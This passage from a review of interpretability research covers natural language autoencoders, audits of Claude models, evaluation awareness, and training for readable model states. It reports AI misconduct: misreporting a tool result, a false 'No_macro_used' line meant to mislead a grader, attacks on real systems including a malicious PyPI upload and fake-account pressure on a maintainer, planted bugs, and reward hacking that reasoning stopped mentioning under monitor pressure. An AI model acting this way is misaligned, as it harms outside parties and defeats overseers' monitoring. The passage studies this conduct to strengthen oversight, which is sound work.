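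Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The noisy copy is

x = a h + b ε

where h is the activation, ε is random noise, and a and b set the balance between them. Lek and colleagues' example uses a ratio b/a of 0.6 and a noisy copy that, after division by a, is (0.55, 0.5). This is slightly closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 1). Working out the probabilities gives the following table.

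| | Without the description | With "horizontal" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of (1, 0) | 51% | 96% |
| Probability of (−1, 0) | 2% | 4% |
| Probability of (0, 1) | 44% | 0% |
| Probability of (0, −1) | 3% | 0% |
| Best estimate, the weighted average | (0.48, 0.41) | (0.91, 0) |
| Squared error | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Without the description, the best estimate is a compromise between right and up. The description rules out "up", so the error almost disappears. Flow-NLA bases the verbalizer's reward on errors like these, summed over many noise levels. Very low noise would reveal the activation whatever the description contained, and very high noise would bring back the original problem. Most of the useful signal therefore comes from the levels in between.

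The researchers compared the methods on three models, again with DeepSeek as the judge. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Target model | Anthropic's released autoencoder | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

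The descriptions also had fewer writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences, and were about as useful for answering questions about the text. But most claims were still false or unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly kept the error rate from rising as it normally does during training, so that it stayed close to or below its level after the warm start. The reward still depends on predicting the activation and not on truth, so a false claim can be rewarded if it helps with the prediction.

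### More layers, more tokens and a reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing changed what the verbalizer receives and added a direct reward for accuracy. They worked with Qwen3-8B and used models to do the reading and grading in their tests. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one helped it reveal concepts the researchers inserted at layer 12 and secret words that were clearest in early layers. On the other tests, this version did about as well as the basic one or better. Adding a learned weighted average of the activations at earlier tokens improved results on the test about the historical period of books but made little difference elsewhere.

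For the accuracy reward, a judge model checked descriptions against the text. Verifiably true claims were rewarded and verifiably false ones were penalised. Fifty further training steps with this reward substantially increased the share of accurate claims. The autoencoder became less sensitive to inserted concepts, but its other results did not clearly get worse. When the researchers applied the reward throughout a long training run, however, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which kept them from being marked false. The reward also covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it could make descriptions better summaries of the text without making their claims about the model's reasoning more reliable.

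Another version makes long transcripts less work to read by describing the average activation over as many as 256 tokens. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. A secret word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging over more tokens diluted it. The researchers also gave Qwen office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. The descriptions sometimes revealed the invention with phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging over more tokens made such phrases more common, until the window became longer than the invented passage. The researchers trained this version separately and did not combine it with the accuracy reward.

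Bazzani and Mossing also found that longer training can make an autoencoder worse for some purposes. Results improved on every test during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions kept getting better at revealing secret words and inserted concepts, but became worse at showing the historical period of a book and the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems, even though reconstruction was still improving. They suspect that the descriptions had replaced facts useful to an auditor with facts that contributed more to the reconstruction score, and they recommend testing autoencoders on a wide range of tasks.

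## Evidence from audits of deployed models

Developers audit a model before releasing it by looking for faults in its behaviour and trying to explain them. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, often to find out how a model had represented its situation when it behaved oddly. Nobody had planted these representations in the models, so the auditors had no known answer to compare each reading with and had to check it in other ways.

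### Odd behaviour in two audits

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to messages written entirely in English. For one message that got a Russian reply, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This idea appeared before the word "vodka" in the message, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

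This pattern suggested that someone had translated users' messages in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Such examples would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from faint cues. The researchers looked for them and found them. This is the most convincing of the audit cases because the reading led to a correct prediction about something outside the model. Retraining without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour. An auditor using an activation oracle would probably not have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian.

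In one case, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and returned to it afterwards. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends with 91" was already active on the original problem, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for "ends in 92" that was active on the tool's result.

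So the model had recorded the sum accurately but misreported what the tool had returned. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test this conclusion about intent.

The Mythos Preview case also concerns intent. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Its written reasoning didn't explain the line. The descriptions mentioned a grader that would check the work, and described the line as a way to mislead it. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false, so the descriptions add only the claim that it was meant for a grader. The main support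 for that claim is the experiment with rewards for even numbers, in which editing a description changed the model's choice. That experiment used Opus 4.6 and an artificial prompt, so it shows that a model can act on an unstated picture of its grader, but doesn't show that Mythos Preview did so here.

Cases like these don't show how often reading a model's representations fails to help, because developers mostly write up the successes. An auditing game, in which an auditor looks for a motive that researchers have planted, can measure this. In one such game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The biases, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate, came from an invented academic paper. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind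 the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered. When the autoencoder was for a layer at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the model, its output mentioned individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

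### Whether the model takes a test for real life

A safety test is informative only if the model would behave the same way outside it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned that it might be in a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

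Evaluation awareness can be treated as a belief that the present situation is not real. Researchers know whether the situation is real, but they have no independent record of what the model believes about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore measured how often signs of this belief appeared and whether the rate changed when it should. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, produced a description for each token, and had a grader model look for references to a test. They flagged a transcript if even one description contained such a reference. As described earlier, this grader agreed with two of the researchers 97 per cent of the time.

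Because one description in 50 is enough, small error rates add up. If each description had an independent chance p of being wrongly flagged, the chance of flagging the whole transcript would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

which is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent and about 39 per cent when p is 1 per cent. That level of agreement, on 186 descriptions, can't rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, so the results on ordinary use matter more. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. False alarms on individual descriptions must therefore be rare, at least in ordinary use.

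Rates were higher in real tests. The method flagged 16 per cent of transcripts in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. In both, the model's written reasoning almost never mentioned being tested. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5 per cent, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested in writing. But the 5 per cent threshold is rough, since 2 flagged transcripts in 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 to about 14 per cent.

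The researchers made three comparisons in which the model's belief ought to change:

- Tests compared with real use, as above. The real conversations included ones flagged for harmful content, which can look like safety tests, and the rate on these was low too.
- Steering. The researchers took the difference between the activations for a prompt that told the model it was undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt, then added it to the model's activations or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, adding it raised the measured rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
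- More realistic prompts. Claude rewrote the users' messages in 11 evaluations. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were within the noise.

One objection is that the descriptions may reflect how artificial a prompt looks rather than what the model believes. A model could represent that a prompt is written like an exam question, just as it represents that a text is a poem, without concluding anything about whether someone is testing it. Some of the flagged descriptions, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", fit this explanation. The comparison with real use and the rewritten prompts don't show which explanation is right, because both change how the prompts look. Steering doesn't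 change the prompt, but it changes the same activations that the verbalizer reads, so the descriptions might mention testing more often even if the model's view of its situation stayed the same.

A change in the model's behaviour would be better evidence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses such a result from Anthropic's audit of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the tests without steering, but showed it about 8 per cent of the time when researchers steered it against evaluation awareness. This suggests that models use some representation of being tested, whether or not it counts as a belief. But the researchers steered a different model, so the result doesn't validate the autoencoder's descriptions of Opus 4.6.

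The method can also miss awareness that the model puts in writing. In the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated suspicion less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. The 50 tokens usually did not include the short passage where it wrote this, but descriptions of the tokens right next to the passage didn't mention a test either. A rate of 26 per cent does not mean that the model was 26 per cent sure it was being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

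### Real systems taken for a simulation

In 2026 several Claude models made the opposite mistake. Anthropic was testing their hacking skills with exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated company and retrieve secret data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems. The true state of the world is known in this case, so the difficulty is in working out what the models took it to be.

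Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) concluded, largely from what the models had written, that they had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* withdrew that diagnosis. Anthropic judged that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone.

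In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Investigators showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the attack, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, Mythos 5 clearly interpreted the evidence as pointing to a real system in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions. In one of them, it noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later decided it was probably in a simulation after all.

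The gap between 79 and 1 per cent exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question about whether the system was real, while the original model often had no reason to address this, and in 27 per cent of its actions it didn't. A simulation was also a reasonable assumption, because according to its instructions the model had no internet access. But in another 72 per cent of its actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and it never systematically tested whether the system was real.

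Anthropic stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to upload the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. By the time it published the package, more than a thousand actions later, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent normally).

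Investigators then edited the transcript to test whether the model's mistaken picture of the world explained the attack. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the exercise just as often, in about 45 per cent of cases. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when investigators added a plain statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload it. The mistaken picture therefore explains only part of the attack, because the model carried on when it thought the target might well be real.

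Similar edits gave different results for two other models.

| Model | What it took the outside systems to be | Effect of editing the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation | Signs of a real system changed what it wrote but not what it did |
| An internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | It always stopped when investigators wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real |
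| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | More evidence that the company was real made no difference; a notice forbidding access cut its activity on the site from 69 to 23 per cent of cases |

Opus 4.7 had the right facts about the company but was wrong about what it was allowed to do, so a monitor that checked only whether the model knew its target was real would have found no problem. The research model's result shows that the conclusion affected its behaviour. Because the investigators supplied that conclusion, the result doesn't show that the model had secretly reached it before.

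Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's activations for unstated doubt that its environment was simulated. The model explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that something was real, although the nearby text contained no such wording. A second tool, which compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word, detected words such as "perhaps" slightly more often when the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6 per cent of tokens, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text). Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model was less sure than it wrote. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions may not reflect doubt. One referred to "a real Stripe Checkout page", which might mean only that the page had loaded properly. Descriptions of the model's later answers mentioned "building a justification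 for continuing", but they may only have summarised an answer that argued the environment was simulated.

It is unclear why Mythos 5 leaned so heavily towards assuming it was in a simulation. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so training may have taught the model to assume this when the evidence is unclear. The written assumption also misled a monitoring model, which flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it reviewed the transcript with the reasoning included, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

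### Outside investigations

A similar incident occurred in July 2026 during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute as unsure at the time "to what extent [the model] believed it was in a fictional test scenario".

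Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that the model did not reliably act on its stated view of its situation. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results. This is useful evidence from outside Anthropic, though it is based on the models' behaviour and reasoning, not their activations.

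One flaw in testing models on recreated incidents is that a model that believes it is in a simulation is right. In Anthropic's own recreation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had written that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they notice the test. Researchers would need a reliable measure of evaluation awareness to determine which explanation is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is a simulation.

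### Monitoring activations

Lindsey reports in the December 2026 update that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Natural language autoencoders are one such method, but when they came out in May, Anthropic considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during a model's training. Anthropic also wrote that it tries to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.

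## Training experiments that aim at more accurate or more readable states

The auditors of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had to read models that nobody had trained to be readable. Better translators do not change the model, and erasing a removal tag corrects only one answer at a time. Some researchers instead change the training, hoping that the model will represent its situation more accurately or in a form that people can check.

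### Supplying the true state

An early attempt used the beaker texts. In *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, a 2022 thesis, Shubham Toshniwal trained BART to write the next instruction in a text and also to describe what every beaker held at that point. In one version these were separate tasks, with the loss

loss = p × (error on the contents) + (1 − p) × (error on the next instruction)

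where p sets the weight of the contents. In another version, the model sometimes had to write the contents first and then the instruction. The true contents were available only during training. To read the state afterwards, Toshniwal gave the model the marker that had introduced the descriptions and compared the probabilities of each beaker's 210 possible contents.

| Training | Beakers correct | All beakers in a text correct | Chose a possible next instruction |
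|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 75.0% | 7.6% | 48% |
| Contents as a separate task | 92.2% | 57.8% | 70% |
| Contents sometimes written before the instruction | 90.1% | 49.3% | 74% |

The last column comes from 100 texts with lists of possible and impossible instructions. Guessing gives about 46 per cent, so the model trained on text alone did no better than chance. Part of the improvement in the other two columns may come from a change in how the state was measured, because the text-only figures are from a linear probe. The last column uses the same test for all three models, so it is better evidence that supervision gave BART a state it could use.

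Most text isn't labelled with the true states it describes, so Toshniwal also tried a substitute. He used another program to guess which earlier words a name or pronoun referred to, and added some of the guesses in brackets to GPT-2's training text. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 59.1 to 61.3 per cent.

### Writing out the state at each step

A model can also write down the state as it works. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on two planning tasks. In Blocksworld, an arm builds a stack by moving one block at a time, and in Logistics, an airplane delivers packages. Some models learned from plans that listed only the actions, and others from plans that gave the complete state after every action.

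The plans came from three sources: random legal actions, random actions that never returned to an earlier state, and a conventional planning program that looks for short solutions. The researchers measured how often a model reached the goal. They also stopped each plan at a random step and checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Task and source of plans | Goal reached: actions only | Goal reached: with states | Valid actions ranked first: actions only | Valid actions ranked first: with states |
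|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, random | 97% | 75% | 80% | 83% |
| Blocksworld, random without repeats | 99% | 98% | 36% | 20% |
| Blocksworld, planning program | 100% | 92% | 9% | 19% |
| Logistics, random | 100% | 5% | 82% | 79% |
| Logistics, random without repeats | 100% | 2% | 33% | 27% |
| Logistics, planning program | 99% | 98% | 4% | 4% |

Writing out the state had no consistent effect on the ranking, while the source of the plans had a large effect. From the middle layers onwards, linear probes could tell valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, whether or not the model had learned to write states, so written states could do little to improve how the models represented validity. But in models trained on random actions without written states, probes did poorly on which block was on top of which, though they could read whether the arm was empty.

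The models trained on the planning program's solutions represented validity clearly but still ranked actions badly. Emami and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can represent more internally than its output probabilities show. But such a model has learned that legal moves rarely occur when they don't help reach the goal, so it could give them low probabilities even if it represents them as legal. The same problem arises with the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games.

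The two results near zero in Logistics are more surprising. After training on random actions with written states, 97 per cent of the model's plans contained only valid actions and 3 per cent contained a wrong state, yet only 5 per cent reached the goal of delivering the packages. The likely cause is the length of the training texts, since adding more plans raised the average success rate of the state-writing models to 97 per cent. Because of text length, the researchers also could not test these models on larger problems, with six to ten blocks.

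### Predicting several tokens ahead

Both methods need labelled states. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues tried to get better states from ordinary sequences by training the model to predict several future tokens at once. Two histories that lead to the same situation have the same possible futures, so this training should make their activations more similar. Small extra layers predict the more distant tokens, and the researchers remove these layers after training.

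The method can also lead a model to predict roads that don't exist. If the training routes are A→C→E and B→D→E, a model at A has to predict that E comes two steps later. Since D also leads to E, learning this can make the model more likely to predict a step from A to D. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this effect in a model with only five states.

Their remedy is to tie each distant prediction to the route actually taken. For a prediction two steps ahead, the loss gains two terms:

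0.1 × ‖ĥ − h‖² + 0.1 × ‖ĥ − e‖²

Here ĥ is the list of numbers from which the model predicts the token two steps ahead, h is the activation it computes after processing the true next token, and e is the target token's embedding. At A, the model must therefore produce something close to its own later activation at C, so D is a poor substitute.

On a street map with 100 intersections, ordinary training gave a typical illegal shortcut a probability of 2.2 in 100,000. Training the model to predict four tokens ahead raised this to 13.3 in 100,000, and adding the extra terms lowered it only to 8.2.

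Results on the Manhattan taxi data were similarly mixed. After training with predictions eight tokens ahead and the extra terms, a probe read the taxi's intersection correctly 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.6 per cent after ordinary training. The compression score, which measures how far the model treats routes to the same place alike, rose from 0.108 to 0.143. When 1 per cent of turns were replaced, the share of valid trips rose from 69.2 to 73.3 per cent. The gains in compression and valid trips are each only about twice the uncertainty in the difference. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285, so a larger share of the distinctions the model drew between situations were false.

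All these models learned from shortest routes. In the original taxi experiments, training on random routes improved compression and resistance to detours far more. Better coverage of the possible states seems to matter more here than the loss function, although chess models lasted longer before failing when they learned from all legal moves instead of only the one a player chose.

### Training a model so that probes can read it

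Even an accurate state may be hard to read. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto argues that improving the translator can't solve this when the activation lacks the content in a readable form. The paper calls a description faithful only if each of its claims is both true and grounded. To test whether a claim such as "the apple is in Box 1" is grounded, one changes it to a false alternative and rebuilds the activation. The claim is grounded if

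score(original description) − score(changed description) > τ

where τ is a small threshold. Faithfulness in this sense concerns what an activation contains, and a faithful description may still leave out how the model uses that content.

By this test, about 2 per cent of the specific claims from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were grounded, although its reconstructions were good. The true share is probably higher, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on template stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code in which false words carried information. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of these coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims remained grounded.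 This is direct evidence of the kind of code that a paraphrase test could miss, though only in an artificial setting.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During training, simple linear classifiers read one of its layers and predict facts that someone has designated in advance, such as which of 64 chosen words occurred in the recent text. The model learns from

loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

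so it has to keep those facts where a linear classifier can find them. Because the model and these classifiers could adapt to each other, Dingeto measured the result with new probes.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model, new probes ranked a present word above an absent one 97 to 99 per cent of the time with the method, and 77 to 80 per cent without it. The method raised language-modelling loss by 0.010 nats, meaning that the model gave the actual next token about 1 per cent less probability on average. This increase can't be distinguished from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or 13 to 18 per cent less probability. An early version with 512 words failed unnoticed because the classifiers lowered their loss by always answering "absent", and new probes found nothing. Dingeto fixed the problem by giving rare and common answers equal weight.

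Two less demanding methods failed. Training the model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions erased the content that probes had been able to read. When a probe was kept fixed while training continued, the representation shifted and the probe's accuracy fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps. The readability gained from RECAP also fades within a few hundred steps if training continues without the classifiers.

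More readable activations only partly helped translators. A new autoencoder for the trained Pythia model named words correctly 44 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for the untreated model. A probe read the activations more accurately and could also be used to check the autoencoder's descriptions. When Dingeto inserted false words into descriptions, choosing the edits that best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe still ranked true words above false ones 95 per cent of the time. A similar probe on the untreated model did no better than chance.

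RECAP's guarantee covers only the designated words, and on other words the trained model was no easier to check than the untreated one. Changing the activations at the layer in question barely affected the model's behaviour, so RECAP can make a fact readable without giving any reason to think the model uses it. A large model's relevant states are also much harder to designate in advance than 64 words.

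### Training a model to report on itself

Asking a model what it did would be simpler than reading its activations if its answers were reliable. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer role to a conversation, alongside the user and the assistant. The observer uses the same network as the assistant and can draw on the activations that produced the assistant's replies. The assistant never receives the observer's answers.

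The researchers trained an observer into Qwen3.6-27B. It answered some questions before the assistant replied, predicting what the assistant would do, with target answers based on five sampled replies. It answered others after a reply, identifying a trait, such as talking like a pirate, caused by an instruction the observer could not see. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, the observer estimated how likely a behaviour would be if someone edited the prompt. Its penalty was (p − q)², where p was its estimate and q was the share of samples in which the behaviour occurred, so an estimate of 0.8 when the share was 0.6 gave a penalty of 0.04. Other training steps kept the assistant's own replies close to the original.

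They tested the observer on five kinds of problem it had not trained on, including changing an answer to please the user, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Each score is the chance that the observer ranks a real case above an innocent one.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
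| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

These scores are for answers without written reasoning. When the observer reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as the external model reading the transcript.

To test whether access to the assistant's own network mattered, the researchers trained two larger models on the same questions about Qwen. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which supports the idea that a model has better access to itself than other models do. However, the external model without this training scored higher than both, so these two may simply have been poor monitors.

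The training had an unplanned benefit. When the researchers asked the newly trained assistant directly about its own transcripts, the score rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and activation oracles improved too. The cause is unclear. The assistant's behaviour may have become easier to spot or its activations easier to decode, or its ability to report on itself may have carried over from the observer.

The correct answers in this training describe the model's behaviour, not what it internally takes to be true. An observer could therefore do well by learning how Qwen usually acts, without reading any particular state. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* leaves open whether this happens. It tested only yes-or-no judgements, included just 40 cases of cheating on code, and used no models with a deliberately planted hidden goal.

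### Training what a model would say if interrupted

If a model reasons with the word directions that the Jacobian lens finds, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation, even when nobody asks it to say anything. Anthropic's researchers tested this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with a method called counterfactual reflection training.

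The researchers started Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten thousand tasks, stopped it at a random turn in each, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a target answer, they gave Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task. They then removed the principles and trained Haiku to write the reflection without them. The training never rewarded or corrected Haiku's actions in the task.

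Nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests. In one set, the model wrote progress reports for 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one in the code. A grader scored each report from 0 for openly admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real, and the average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-play scenarios with a hidden instruction to deceive the user, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model refused and told the user about the instruction.

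The lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "honestly" before the model wrote anything. The researchers removed the directions for such words from the activations of both the original and the trained model.

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

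On the fabrication test, removing the words undid nearly all of the improvement but did not affect the original model, which is good evidence that the new internal content caused the improvement. The role-play result is less clear, because removing the words also made the original model more deceptive.

The fabrication test is fairly similar to the training, because some of the training reflections identified a dishonest step the model had already taken, and a progress report is another place to disclose one. The role-play scenarios are less similar. The researchers did not measure in either case whether the model's representation of the facts became more accurate. The model may have represented the bug as planted all along, and training may have made it more likely to say so.

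### Pressure on a readable channel

All of these methods depend on some channel that people can read, and training can change what appears in that channel without changing what the model does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without properly doing the task, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

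Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26 per cent more common, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also grew by 26 per cent, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

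In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty was therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking, and Google cites this case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI had found something similar in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of the written reasoning to the reward improved agents' behaviour when the pressure was light, but under strong pressure the agents hid their intent and continued to hack at a significant rate.

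Training can put the same pressure on a written-out state. Suppose a planner has to list the position of every block after each move, and training penalises any plan whose list reveals an illegal move. The planner can avoid the penalty by making only legal moves, or by writing a false list that hides an illegal one. In Blocksworld, a simulator tracks where the blocks are, so training can mark the false list as wrong. An agent working on someone's files or accounts often has no such simulator, and a grader may have little evidence beyond what the agent has written.

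A training penalty that looks harmless can make a model's written state harder to read. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a task in which a model tracks coin flips in its reasoning. A length penalty that conflicted with the task led the model to abbreviate, and readers could no longer be certain which state it was tracking. Penalties that didn't conflict with the task left the reasoning clear.

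Training a model against a probe or a trained observer may make that monitor less reliable. Dingeto warns that a model could route its computation around the part of an activation that a probe monitors. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* recommends against using an observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. The observer and the assistant share one network, and training the observer had already changed how the assistant behaved.
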